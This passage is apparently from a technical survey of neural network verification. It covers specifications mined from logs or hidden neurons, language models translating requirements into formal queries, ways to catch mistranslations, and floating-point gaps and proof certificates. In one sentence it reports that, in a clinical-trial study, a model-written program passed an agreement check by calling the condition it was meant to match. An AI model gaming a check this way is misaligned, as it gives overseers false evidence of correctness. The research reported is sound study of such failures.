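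They tested it on two neural networks, Pensieve and Aurora. Pensieve chooses the bitrate, and so the picture quality, of the next piece of a video from six options between 300 and 4,300 kilobits per second (kbps). The trusted algorithms for this task are a buffer-based one, which chooses based on how much video the player has stored, and model predictive control (MPC). Aurora decides how fast a computer sends data over a network, a task called congestion control. The trusted algorithms for this task are BBR and Cubic, which are older than Aurora and run inside operating systems.

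SpecTRA works from logs of the older algorithms' decisions and does not need their code. For video, it goes through these steps:

1. Divide the range of each input into 100 equal parts. The inputs are the seconds of stored video and the last three download times.
2. Keep the cells for which the logs contain enough decisions by both algorithms.
3. List every bitrate that either algorithm chose in each cell, and drop the cell if the list contains all six, since it then rules nothing out.
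4. Group nearby cells whose lists fit within a common set of at most five bitrates. The clustering method, DBSCAN, looks for dense groups and ignores outliers.
5. Draw the smallest box around each group. The box is the precondition, and the postcondition permits every bitrate on the group's lists.

This took less than 30 seconds and produced 30 specifications for video and one for congestion control. In one of the video specifications, the player has 4 to 5 seconds of video stored, the last two downloads took 2.8 to 6.6 seconds each, and the one before took 5.4 to 9.2 seconds. The network must choose 300 or 750 kbps. That is sensible because each piece of video lasts 4 seconds, so the player has barely one piece left and the next may arrive too late.

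Chaudhary and colleagues measure the result by support and confidence. Support is the share of recorded decisions that fall within at least one precondition. Confidence is the share of those decisions that satisfy every specification that applies to them. On the test recordings, the figures were:

| Whose decisions | Support | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer-based algorithm | 96% | 100% |
| MPC | 59% | 87% |
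| Pensieve, three sizes | 13% to 26% | 97% to 99% |
| BBR | 74% | 81% |
| Cubic | 79% | 79% |
| Aurora, three versions | 96% to 100% | 100% |

Specifications that experts wrote by hand for the same two tasks in 2021 covered between 1% and 7% of the older algorithms' test decisions, and those in the 2023 verification competition covered none. The logs hold more than 100,000 video decisions and about 170,000 congestion-control decisions. Rare situations can matter, but a proof of the competition's properties would not show an operator how the network handles ordinary traffic.

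MPC's confidence is 87%, so it breaks specifications generated partly from its own behaviour. The cause is probably step 5, because a box drawn around a group also includes cells that do not belong to the group. In the published list, for example, one specification permits 2,850 kbps for some nearly empty buffers, so one of the algorithms, presumably MPC, must have chosen it there. Another specification, whose box contains the first one's entire box, rules out 2,850 kbps. Since all 30 specifications apply together, the set forbids a choice that a trusted algorithm made.

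### What the verifier found in Pensieve and Aurora

Chaudhary and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on each specification with a limit of ten minutes.

| Network | Proved | Violated | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve, small | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Pensieve, medium | 2 | 22 | 6 |
| Pensieve, large | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| Aurora, each of three versions | 0 | 0 | 1 |

They also used an attack to find violations in the large version of Pensieve and examined two of them. In the first, the player had only one piece of video stored and the last download had been slow, yet Pensieve chose 4,300 kbps, the highest bitrate, which could easily make the video freeze. The buffer-based algorithm would have chosen 300 kbps. In the second, the player had plenty of video stored and only the latest download had been slow, but Pensieve chose the lowest bitrate, while the buffer-based algorithm would have chosen 1,850 kbps.

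The first choice is hard to defend. The second is merely cautious, and whether that is a fault depends on how far the older algorithm can be trusted. Chaudhary and colleagues call their specifications "guidance rather than strict requirements", because developers want the network to outperform the algorithms it replaces.

The number of violated specifications also makes Pensieve look worse than it is in use. In the test recordings, 13% to 26% of its decisions fell under a specification, and at least 97% of those complied. The verifier reports a violation if it finds a single bad input in a box, and that input may never occur in use. The specifications restrict only the stored video and the last three download times. Chaudhary and colleagues let Pensieve's other inputs vary over their whole observed ranges, so a counterexample can combine values that never appear together.

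The congestion control specification is much weaker than its figures suggest. Over a wide range of network conditions, it requires only that Aurora change its sending rate, in either direction. BBR and Cubic themselves left the rate unchanged in about a fifth of the covered test cases. Aurora complied every time, but it could break the rule only by outputting exactly zero, which almost never happens because its output is a real number.

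α,β-CROWN ran out of time on all three versions of Aurora. Yet in exact arithmetic, the specification is false for any sensible version. Aurora's output cannot jump either, so if it is positive at one point in the box and negative at another, it is zero somewhere in between. To satisfy the specification, Aurora would have to raise its rate everywhere in the box or lower it everywhere, and a controller like that would be useless. The error came from reducing a continuous output to "plus", "minus" and "zero", which SpecTRA needs because it works with a finite list of outputs.

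### Specifications over hidden neurons

Boxes do not work well for images. Two handwritten 1s can differ greatly in individual pixels, so a box wide enough to contain both would also contain many images that are not 1s. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) instead describes the inputs by their effect on the network's hidden neurons.

An activation pattern lists some neurons that must be on (have positive output) and some that must be off. In the two-input network whose bounds we computed by hand earlier, the pattern "h₁ on, h₂ off" selects every input with x₁ > x₂. These inputs form a triangle, which no single box can match.

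To find the pattern for the digit 1, Geng and colleagues run all the training images of 1s through the network. A neuron joins the pattern if it is on for at least 99% of them or off for at least 99%. The specification is then

for all x: if x follows the pattern for 1, then class(f(x)) = 1.

This specification has no reference image and no ε. Geng and colleagues used Marabou to prove it for a network with four layers of 256 neurons. Of the 1,135 test images of 1s, 959 (84%) follow the pattern, so the proof covers images that were not used to build the pattern. The 84% applies only to the digit 1, although their abstract gives it as the figure for the dataset. Across all ten digits, 78% of the test images follow the pattern for their own digit, with 8s lowest at 71%.

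The 99% threshold is a compromise. At 100%, a digit's pattern includes only neurons that behave the same way for every training image of that digit. The pattern for 1 then covers 99% of the test images of 1s but also eight images of other digits, and Geng and colleagues could construct inputs that follow the patterns of any two digits at once. They proved that no input can do this at 99%. At 90%, the patterns include many more neurons, each of which excludes some images, so the pattern for 1 covers only 11% of the 1s.

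They had less success with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They combined a pattern with local robustness, so an input had to follow the pattern and stay within ε of a given photograph. With ε at 0.12, ten times the earlier limit, they proved the property for three of seven photographs, each against a single wrong class. The proofs needed a threshold of 90%. For the digits, patterns at that threshold cover only 8% of test images, so the CIFAR-10 result may apply to few real photographs.

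### Wider patterns

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, looked for neurons that a pattern does not need. Their method drops one neuron at a time and uses Marabou to check whether the proof still succeeds. It restores the neuron if the proof fails or Marabou takes longer than five minutes. Each neuron left out makes the pattern easier for an input to follow.

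| Digit | Neurons before | Neurons after | Test images covered before | Test images covered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 480 | 71.5% | 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 | 491 | 70.1% | 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 | 506 | 75.2% | 97.5% |

The method calls Marabou once per neuron, or more than 700 times for each digit. A faster version, which drops random groups of neurons, needs only 25 to 33 calls and still reaches 93% to 94% coverage. By comparison, the 2024 paper reports that local robustness with ε = 0.2 covers no test images.

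On a classifier for breast cancer data with 32 neurons per layer, the same method cut the patterns from about 100 neurons to about 30 and raised coverage from roughly 80% to 95%. Verification was infeasible for VGG-19, a large image classifier, so Geng and colleagues estimated its patterns from adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool the network. The patterns rejected all the new adversarial images generated to test them, but this does not prove that they exclude every such image.

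The coverage for the digits is impressive, but it does not show that the network classifies them correctly. The widest possible pattern for 1 would contain exactly the inputs that the network classifies as 1. The specification would then be "if the network outputs 1, it outputs 1", which is true of any network. If a network misclassifies certain 7s as 1s, its pattern for 1 can include those 7s, and the proof will still succeed. In the 2022 experiments, 24 test images followed the pattern of a digit other than the one on their label. Geng and colleagues attribute such cases to ambiguous or mislabelled images, and some do look ambiguous, but the proof cannot show whether the label or the network is wrong.

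A failed proof is no more informative about correctness, since the usual response is to add neurons to the pattern until the proof succeeds.

The patterns are also specific to one network. After retraining, neuron 57 may respond to something else, so a developer has to find the patterns again and cannot use the old ones to judge the new network. The boxes from AutoSpec and SpecTRA refer only to inputs and outputs, so they still apply to a replacement network.

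### Rules from a single layer

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) combines activation patterns with decision trees. The tool, which automates a method from 2019, trains a tree on the neuron values in one layer. Each path through the tree gives a rule, such as "if these neurons are on and those are off, the answer is 2". Marabou then tries to prove the rule, but only within the range of values that the training images produced.

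One rule for the digit 5 took 15 seconds to prove and covers 78% of the test images of 5s, but there was very little to prove because its conditions already exclude every other digit except 9. The conditions apply to the last layer, which has ten neurons, evidently one score per digit. They require the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6, the score for 9 to be at most 2,664 and the other eight to be at most 1,778.3.

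A rule for the digit 2 uses a hidden layer of 32 neurons and was much harder to prove. After 20 minutes, Marabou had proved that inputs that follow the rule are never classified as 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, but had run out of time on 0, 1 and 3. This rule covers only 18% of the test images of 2s. When a proof fails, Prophecy shrinks the region and tries again, if necessary until the region contains a single training image. The proof always succeeds at that point, so a user has to check how large a region the final proof covers.

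Gopinath and colleagues also tried the tool on CLIP, a large network that matches images with captions. They looked for rules that predict whether CLIP will classify a picture of a car or a truck correctly. They had only 497 images, with 263,168 neuron values for each, so a tree could easily find rules that fit the training images by chance. The main rule for correct answers was right about every training image it covered, but only 67% of the test images it covered. The published precision and recall imply that CLIP classified 100 of the 149 test images correctly, which is also 67%, so the rule did no better than picking images at random.

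A better use for these rules is to split up the proof of a human-written property. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that precondition A implies postcondition B, as with the ACAS Xu properties. Prophecy finds a pattern σ in a middle layer that implies B. The verifier then has to prove only that A implies σ, using only the layers up to σ, and the engineer can reuse σ for other properties that involve B. It does not matter here that σ came from the network, because the engineer supplied A and B.

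## Can language models turn plain requirements into specifications?

Recorded data and older algorithms show how a system has behaved, but people usually state what they want from a network only in plain language. Language models already turn traffic rules and crash reports into test scenarios, so researchers have begun using them to write specifications too.

### From a sentence about a bird to a query

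The most direct attempt for neural networks is the prototype by Elboher and colleagues. Their main example is the requirement "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." No single query can express this for every photograph, because the beak is in a different place each time. The prototype therefore builds a new query for each photograph:

1. A language model reads the sentence and extracts the object ("bird beak") and the operation ("occlude").
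2. Grounding DINO, a program that finds objects from a written description, draws a box around the beak.
3. The user looks at the box. If the user rejects it, the run ends with "unknown".
4. A program writes the specification from the coordinates of the box and the operation.
5. An existing verifier, which needs no changes, checks the specification.

For a photograph x, the specification is

for all x′ in B(x, box): N(x′) = N(x),

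where N(x) is the species that the network names and B(x, box) is the set of images that result from masking the box. This is a form of local robustness in which only the pixels inside the box may change.

Tabular data needs no detector, because each attribute has a fixed place in the input. For sound, a detector would have to find when, say, a drill is running. Elboher and colleagues describe this audio version but did not build it.

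### How often each step works

They tested the prototype on two networks. One has three layers and rates the credit risk of customers in a German dataset of 1,000 people. The other is ResNet-18, an image classifier, which they used to distinguish 200 bird species. GPT 5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash extracted the objects and operations. In "minimal" mode the models returned only an object's name, such as "cat", and in "detailed" mode they could return a phrase, such as "the left cat". People judged all the results by hand.

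| Data | Language model and mode | Correct object or attribute | Correct operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | GPT 5 Mini, detailed | 95% | 98% |
| Birds | GPT 5 Mini, minimal | 98% | 95% |
| Birds | Gemini 3 Flash, detailed | 85% | 95% |
| Birds | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | 95% | 98% |
| Credit | GPT 5 Mini, minimal | 98% | 100% |
| Credit | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | 98% | 98% |

Finding the object in the photograph was much harder. With GPT 5 Mini's descriptions and a low confidence threshold, Grounding DINO found the right region 55% of the time in both modes. With a high threshold, it did so 23% of the time in detailed mode and 38% in minimal mode.

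Elboher and colleagues also report that at least one of the four settings found the right region in 83% of cases. They hope that better detection or a combination of settings will come closer to this figure. But a program can't reach 83% just by running all four settings, because it could get up to four different boxes and would have no way to pick the right one. Someone who can already see where the beak is has to choose. The figure is also less impressive than it looks, because four settings with these success rates would reach about 90% if they succeeded independently.

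A person can easily look through four boxes for one photograph, but would have to do it 11,788 times to cover the whole bird dataset. A script can write ordinary local robustness specifications for the same photographs without human help.

The paper doesn't report how many sentences the tests used, which verifier ran or how many of the generated queries it settled. The one complete run it shows starts from the question "Can the prediction change if the purple thorn in the bottom is noisier?" The detector put its box around the lower of several purple flowers, and the run ended with a counterexample. The evaluation therefore supports the claim that the prototype can produce usable queries, but it doesn't show how often those queries lead to a proof.

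### What gets lost in translation

Even when every step works as intended, the formula for the hidden beak doesn't mean the same as the sentence it translates. It expresses "classified correctly" as N(x′) = N(x), which, like other local robustness properties, also holds if the network makes the same mistake on x and x′. This ResNet-18 has an accuracy of 74.58%, so for about a quarter of the photographs the formula can hold even though the classification is wrong. Replacing N(x) with the dataset's label would fix this.

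"Occluded" is a problem too. The instructions to the language model list nine operations, including "remove", "add noise" and "rotate", but not "occlude", and the model has to choose exactly one. If it chooses "remove" and the program fills the box with grey, B contains a single image, and running the network once is enough to check the property without a verifier. But a leaf in front of the beak could be any colour, so a proof for the grey patch doesn't cover it. Allowing any colour in a box of 20 by 20 pixels leaves 1,200 colour values free to vary, which makes the property far harder to prove.

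For the credit network, the example is "The credit decision should not change for applicants younger than 50." Elboher and colleagues translate the age condition as "at most 50", which wrongly includes people who are exactly 50. This is harmless because it only makes the requirement slightly stricter. It matters more that the published instructions have the language model return only an attribute and one of three actions ("increase", "decrease" or "change"), which leaves no place for the number 50. The high scores for credit data therefore show that the models picked the right attribute and action, but not that the finished query matched the sentence.

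The user approves only the box, so their approval catches none of this. It also can't catch a wrong operation, which the language models chose in 2% to 5% of the bird cases.

### Why a wrong translation is dangerous

As with the wrongly scaled braking queries, a mistranslation that makes the specification too strict often leads to a counterexample that reveals the error. If the mistranslation makes the specification too lenient, the verifier may return "holds", and nobody has a reason to recheck the specification.

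Suppose a language model translates the braking requirement but omits "or more" from "10 m/s or more", writing x₁ = 0.25 instead of x₁ ≥ 0.25. The verifier then proves that the car brakes properly at a closing speed of exactly 10 m/s. The proof is valid, but the network may still fail to brake at a closing speed of 30 m/s. The verifier can't detect the mistake because the engineer's sentence isn't part of its input.

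Asking a model to check its own specification is a weak safeguard, since it may misinterpret the requirement the same way twice. Better checks use a program, a person, or at least a model that was not given the requirement.

### Checks with a solver and with examples

The quickest checks miss this mistake. The type checker that Roy and colleagues designed for VNN-LIB 2.0 accepts x₁ = 0.25 because the constraint compares an input with a number of the right type. The satisfiability check, which looks for an input that meets the precondition, also passes, because a gap of 18 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s meet it. This check catches only specifications that cover no inputs. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Model Checking*, built a similar safeguard into a tool for ordinary software. The tool records a result as inconclusive if the checker reports success but had no conditions to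 check.

Examples of acceptable and unacceptable outputs catch the mistake. The engineer might record that at 18 m and 30 m/s, a brake command of 0.8 is acceptable and one of 0.1 is not. A program can check the specification against these examples with simple arithmetic, without the network or a verifier. The mistranslated specification accepts the command of 0.1 because its precondition doesn't cover 30 m/s, so the program reports an error. An example that marks no braking at 25 m as acceptable would test for the opposite mistake, a specification that is too strict.

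In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) used such examples to measure how well language models write specifications for ordinary programs. They took 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website, and had agents (language models that can run tools and revise their work) write a precondition and a postcondition for each. The examples included "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break one another's programs. A specification passed only if it gave the right verdict on every example.

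The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models passed 51.1% to 57.8%, and models with downloadable weights passed 21.5% to 25.5%. Some specifications left out assumptions about the input, some accepted wrong outputs and some rejected right ones. In one example, a program has to find the first 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. A specification that requires only that the chosen position contain a 20 would also accept the position of the last 20.

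These models are no longer the newest, so current ones may do better. But the measured success fell steadily as Agarwal and colleagues added more, and more varied, examples, so some of the specifications that passed are probably also wrong. They also tried a language model as the judge, and it missed 26% of the failures the examples had exposed.

### Translating back into plain language

Another check is to translate the specification back into plain language, so that people who can't read formulas can check it. This works only if the translator doesn't know what the specification was supposed to mean. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives one language model the formal text without the requirement and has it describe what the text guarantees. A second model then compares this description with the requirement. In the braking example, the description would contain "a closing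 speed of exactly 10 m/s", and the comparison should reveal that "or more" is missing.

One of their test cases is a program that should remove the first element of a list. Its specification had a wrong index, which made it remove the last element instead. The translation back described the result as all elements except the last, and the second model reported the mismatch.

Amster and colleagues tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal texts in four languages. One of the four is Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The Dafny pairs included 182 deliberate mismatches, all with programs that passed verification. The method caught 94.5% of these mismatches and accepted 91.7% of the correct pairs. The average of those two rates was 93.1%, compared with 84.0% for a single model given the requirement and the formal text together. In the other three languages,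 the average was about 88% to 91% for the method and 80% to 82% for the single model.

That still lets through about one faulty Dafny specification in eighteen. Most of the mismatches came from mechanical edits, such as a changed number or a negated statement, so the results may not carry over to the mistakes language models make on their own. The advantage over a single model also depends on which model is the judge. In a variant where the judge also saw the formal text, the advantage over a well-instructed single model nearly vanished with the strongest judge.

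Fixed rules can translate a specification back into English without a language model. Guta and Kusper (2025) tried this with the requirements for a web shop in *LLM-based framework to support the construction of valid formal models*. A language model turned the requirements into diagrams, and templates turned the diagrams back into English for the author to approve. The results were hard to compare with the originals. For example, "Add item to cart with quantity" came back as a description of an item with ten data fields and its links to other objects. Guta and Kusper concluded that mechanical translation isn't enough and that their prototype wasn't ready for practical use.

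Templates may work better for neural network queries, which often consist of a few ranges and an inequality. "Gap from 0 to 20 m, closing speed exactly 10 m/s, brake command at least 0.5" is easy to check against the engineer's sentence. For images, a list of pixel coordinates means nothing to a reader, so showing the user the box on the photograph is probably the best translation available.

### Translating twice

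A solver can also expose a mistake by comparing two separate translations of the same sentence. If they are not equivalent, it returns a case that one allows and the other forbids. For example, if one translation has x₁ = 0.25 and the other has x₁ ≥ 0.25, the solver might return a gap of 18 m, a closing speed of 30 m/s and no braking. The engineer then only has to decide whether that case is acceptable.

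*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) measured how often two translations of the same text agree, using the entry conditions of 96 clinical trials, such as limits on age or blood values. One translation was a formal condition and the other was a program, both written by language models. The Dafny verifier then checked whether the program matched the condition. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote both separately, they agreed in 59.3% of the usable cases. They contradicted each other in 26.4%, and in the rest one version left out something that the other included. A pair of newer models, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini, agreed in only 34.4%.

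These figures probably exaggerate how unreliable the models are, because the instructions themselves caused some disagreement. The model writing the formal condition was told to follow the exact wording, while the model writing the program was told to infer limits that the text only implies. The study also shows that agreement can easily become meaningless. When both models received the same list of already extracted facts, the check succeeded at the first attempt in 50 of 52 cases, because they had nothing left to disagree about. In one later case, the program passed by calling the formal condition it was supposed to match.

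Agreement between two translations by the same model is weak evidence that either is correct, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, asked a model 30 times to specify a program that finds the last place where a list decreases and returns −1 if there is none. Five answers were correct. Eight shared the same mistake, which let the program return −1 for any list, so choosing the most common answer would have given the wrong specification.

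One method has the model write each specification twice, in two specially constructed languages with different building blocks. The model can't reuse the structure of one answer in the other, so it is less likely to repeat a mistake. The method accepts a specification only if a solver proves that both versions mean the same thing. On two sets of programming problems, this raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% and 42.9% over the best alternative.

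### When people disagree about the sentence

None of these checks can settle what an ambiguous sentence means. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) shows how common this problem is for C programs. Three language models wrote the specifications needed to verify 303 functions with VeriFast, a verifier for programs that create and change data structures in memory. Each model received each function's intended behaviour in three forms, as plain language, as a formal precondition and postcondition, and as a more complete formal version, which gave 2,727 results.

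VeriFast verified 31.4% of them overall and 24.6% of those that started from plain language. These rates are a poor guide to how well language models would write neural network queries. Most failures came from VeriFast's own syntax and the detailed notes on memory it requires, and a neural network query has no such notes. The models were also fairly old (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o), and each had one attempt, without seeing the verifier's error messages.

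The models preserved meaning less reliably when they started from plain language. Given a formal precondition and postcondition, they produced an equivalent or stronger version 97% of the time. Given a plain-language description, they did so 83% of the time, and about one result in eight was weaker than the description. Of the 116 weakened specifications in the whole study, 114 came from plain language.

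At least two researchers judged each result, and they often disagreed. Their agreement on preconditions and postconditions had a kappa of 0.38, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Fan and colleagues recorded more than 275 conflicts over the plain-language cases, which they attribute to ambiguous descriptions. The 83% therefore depends partly on the judges' opinions, as does any accuracy figure based on people judging translations by eye, including those for the bird photographs. If two careful readers can't agree on what a sentence requires, its author has to decide before anyone can say whether the translation is right.

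### Agents that propose and solvers that check

Work on ordinary software has gone further in letting agents write specifications, run a checker and revise. In the tool by Sun and colleagues, the agent proposes a precondition for each function and a model checker tests it. In their example, a function reads four bytes from memory, and the agent first requires only that the address not be empty. The checker returns a counterexample with fewer than four readable bytes, so the agent changes the precondition to require four.

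Such a loop could hide real faults, because an agent that keeps narrowing the precondition will eventually exclude every failure. For the braking controller, ruling out negative gaps was a legitimate repair, but adding "the gap is at least 19 m" would hide a failure at 18 m. Sun and colleagues therefore accept a narrower precondition only if the rest of the program is known to satisfy it. A loop for neural networks would need a similar check on which inputs can occur.

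*Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) adds a useful filtering step. Its language models split a document into single requirements, discard those that can't be checked against the available model of the system, and translate the rest into queries for the model checker UPPAAL. The bird prototype has no such filter, since its language model must choose one of the nine operations even when none fits.

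For neural networks, comparable work from 2026 is scarce. In the closest project, *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn a plain-language specification into the network itself rather than into a formal specification. They generated 30 tasks, including check-digit schemes, routing tables, calendars and tax schedules. For each task, a fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that sets every weight of a small network without any training. They proved that 25 of the 30 first attempts were exact. The other five, all tax schedules, were within 11 cents of the correct tax at every whole dollar.

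One network in an earlier set of 15 was meant to give the day of the week for any date from 1600 to 2399. The model had written one constant as 4 instead of 5, so every answer was a day off. After correcting the constant, Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved the network exact by running it on every date in the range.

These results show that a current model can follow a precise description very closely, but not that it can interpret a vague one. The 30 tasks came from a program that generated exact rules, and reference solutions existed before the model started. Functions like these also differ from a task such as recognising birds because, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge, they have an exact right answer for every input that an ordinary program can compute.

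### From how to prove to what to prove

*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, November 2026) argued that the bottleneck in verification by agents has moved from "how to prove" to "what to prove". The paper was responding to OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source libraries. To avoid writing specifications, OSS-Verify reused the libraries' existing short test programs and proved that these never crash on any input up to 64 MB.

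Lim and colleagues use a small example library that reads data from a stream to show what this can miss. The library's test program opens the stream, reads once and closes it, and the proof that the test program never crashes is valid. But if a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The proof doesn't cover this case because the test program never reads twice.

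Lim and colleagues had agents write broader test programs, which call a library's functions in any permitted order, for 29 of the libraries. On average, these use 89.3% of each library's functions, compared with 22.1% for the old test programs. People still reviewed every new test program. Two encryption libraries were left out because a test program for more than 2,000 functions would be too large to review properly. Nobody has yet proved the new test programs free of crashes, and Lim and colleagues expect this to be harder, so how to prove is still a problem.

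*Intent Formalization* (2026) makes the same point about specifications more bluntly, saying that "verification tools remain idle without them". This fits ACAS Xu well, since the best verifiers now settle all of its instances in the competition, but the properties are still those from 2017. For networks that are harder to verify, such as the competition's vision transformers, writing the specification and checking it are both still problems. Even if a sentence like the one about the beak were translated perfectly, the verifier might only return "unknown".

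## Does a proof about the network hold for the system that runs it?

When a verifier returns "holds" for the braking query, it has proved a property of a mathematical function. The car runs a program that rounds its results, and its output controls real brakes. The proof may not hold for the program or the car, and the verifier's answer may itself be wrong.

### Rounding and the order of addition

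The usual 32-bit floating-point format keeps about seven significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Here is the same sum in two orders:

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the sum in brackets should be −99,999,999. But near 100 million the format can represent only multiples of 8, so the result rounds to −100,000,000 and the 1 is lost. If this sum were the brake command, the car would brake fully with one order of addition and not at all with the other.

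Numbers that large are unusual inside a network, and most rounding differences are tiny. But an ONNX file doesn't fix the order of addition, and fast methods for computing convolutions rearrange the sums. Manino, Farias and colleagues write in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) that the resulting differences are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs neural network verifiers produce. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard had demonstrated the problem some years earlier by finding inputs that broke robustness properties a verifier had proved.

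Rounding can also break a property of a single operation. SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), is an alternative to ReLU that never decreases as x grows in exact arithmetic, but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. Manino and colleagues give the example of x = 15, where the result is 0.9375, and x = 15.00000286, where it is 0.93749994. The decrease happens because adding 1 takes the denominator past 16, where neighbouring floating-point numbers are twice as far apart as they are near 15, and the denominator rounds up enough to make the fraction smaller.

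Such effects seldom overturn a counterexample. Manino and colleagues translated two benchmarks from the 2022 verification competition into C and replayed the counterexamples that verifiers had found for 208 properties. The C code still violated 206 of the properties. A "holds" verdict is more fragile than a "violated" one because it depends on the input that comes closest to a violation, where a small error can matter.

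Cordeiro and colleagues see two ways to close this implementation gap. Developers can verify the program that runs, or they can show that a guarantee about the idealised network extends to that program. A simple way to do the second is to use a safety margin. If the verifier proves that the exact brake command is at least 0.501, and developers show that rounding changes it by at most 0.001, the real command is at least 0.5. The rounding bound is hard to establish because it has to cover every input the precondition allows and every order of addition the car's chip might use.

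### Verifying the program itself

Tools that verify ordinary C programs already take rounding into account, so Manino and colleagues tested how well they handle neural networks. Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 C programs, each with a property to check. The programs range from single mathematical functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The researchers knew most of the right answers in advance, because they had built the program around the answer or had tried every possible 32-bit input. For the properties from the 2022 competition that were supposed to hold, they had to rely on verifiers that ignore rounding.

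Eight leading software verifiers had 15 minutes for each program. On average, they were right on 11% of the programs, wrong on 3%, and reached no answer on the rest. The table compares CBMC, which solved the most programs, with ESBMC, which solved the most without giving a wrong answer.

| Kind of program (number) | CBMC, right | CBMC, wrong | ESBMC, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers (86) | 69 | 7 | 72 |
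| Activation functions (57) | 23 | 33 | 27 |
| Mathematical functions (58) | 22 | 33 | 25 |
| Networks with limited sensitivity to input changes (108) | 55 | 0 | 16 |
| 3-SAT problems as networks (96) | 41 | 24 | 16 |
| Networks that approximate a polynomial (96) | 45 | 0 | 6 |
| Hopfield networks, which correct errors in their input (80) | 36 | 24 | 0 |
| Controllers from the 2022 competition (296) | 80 | 0 | 0 |
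| Probability networks from the 2022 competition (35) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Manino and colleagues are involved in developing ESBMC, but they ran it unmodified, with the settings from a software verification competition.

All 121 of CBMC's wrong answers were false alarms. Another tool, PeSCo, made the more dangerous mistake of declaring ten faulty programs safe. Many of the errors occurred because the verifiers had no source code for functions such as exponentials. When Manino and colleagues supplied the code of a standard math library, nearly all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong answers on the affected programs disappeared, with hardly any loss of correct answers.

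On the 3-SAT problems, these tools trail far behind the ones that ignore rounding. ESBMC solved only networks with five or eight variables, while the best tools in VNN-COMP 2026 managed up to 100. A proof about the actual program is therefore realistic for a single small layer, but for most whole networks, developers have to settle for a proof that assumes exact arithmetic.

### What a proof certificate contains

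Manino and colleagues also ran the versions of ESBMC from 2018 to 2026 on their benchmark. Around 2022 and 2023, the tool suddenly classified many more programs as safe, often wrongly. One of its proof methods had been implemented incorrectly, and nobody noticed until the first edition of NeuroCodeBench appeared. The number of wrong answers then fell from 295 to zero. Most users don't have a list of correct answers like the benchmark's, so they need another way to detect a verifier's mistakes.

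A proof certificate is a record of the verifier's reasoning that a smaller, separate program can check. A counterexample serves as the certificate for a "violated" result, but a certificate for a "holds" result has to account for every input.

The two-input network from the proof by hand makes a convenient example. It computes y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) for inputs between 0 and 1, and the claim is that y is at most 1.5. The certificate is a tree with two branches, x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ ≤ x₂. In the first branch, y = x₁ − x₂, and the certificate lists the constraints that contradict one another:

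y > 1.5, y = x₁ − x₂, x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≥ 0.

Combining them gives 1.5 < x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1, which is impossible. The second branch is the same with x₁ and x₂ swapped. The checker only has to confirm that the branches cover every case and that each ends in a contradiction. It doesn't matter how the verifier found the branches or how many others it tried first.

Marabou can produce proof trees of this kind, but doing so makes it slower, as Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) explain in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*. The tree grows with every split, so certificates can use a lot of memory. Marabou also has to switch off some of its shortcuts because it can't record them in a certificate.

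The checker could have bugs too, so in 2025 Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote one for Marabou with its own proof of correctness. They used Imandra, a system for running programs and proving theorems about them. If a certificate passes this check, there is no need to trust Marabou for that query. The certificate still applies to the network in exact arithmetic, so it doesn't close the implementation gap.

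### Smaller certificates from smaller networks

Elboher and colleagues propose to shorten certificates by shrinking the network first. Suppose a neuron's value always lies between 0.4 and 0.5 for inputs that satisfy the precondition, and it feeds into the next layer with a weight of 2. It then contributes between 0.8 and 1 to that layer. CORA can delete the neuron and add that whole range to the next layer instead. The smaller network then returns a range that always contains the original network's output. If no output in that range violates the property, the original network can't violate it either.

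The certificate needs a proof about the smaller network and a proof that the smaller network's ranges contain the original network's outputs. Marabou can already produce the first, and Elboher and colleagues work out how to produce the second. If the smaller network fails on an input that the original handles correctly, the method restores some neurons and tries again. It produces certificates only after an ordinary verification run has succeeded, so any fast verifier can do the search.

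Elboher and colleagues expect the certificates to be considerably smaller, but they leave measuring them to later work. The reduction in size will depend on how many neurons the method can delete before the ranges become too wide to prove anything.

### Proving part of a verifier correct

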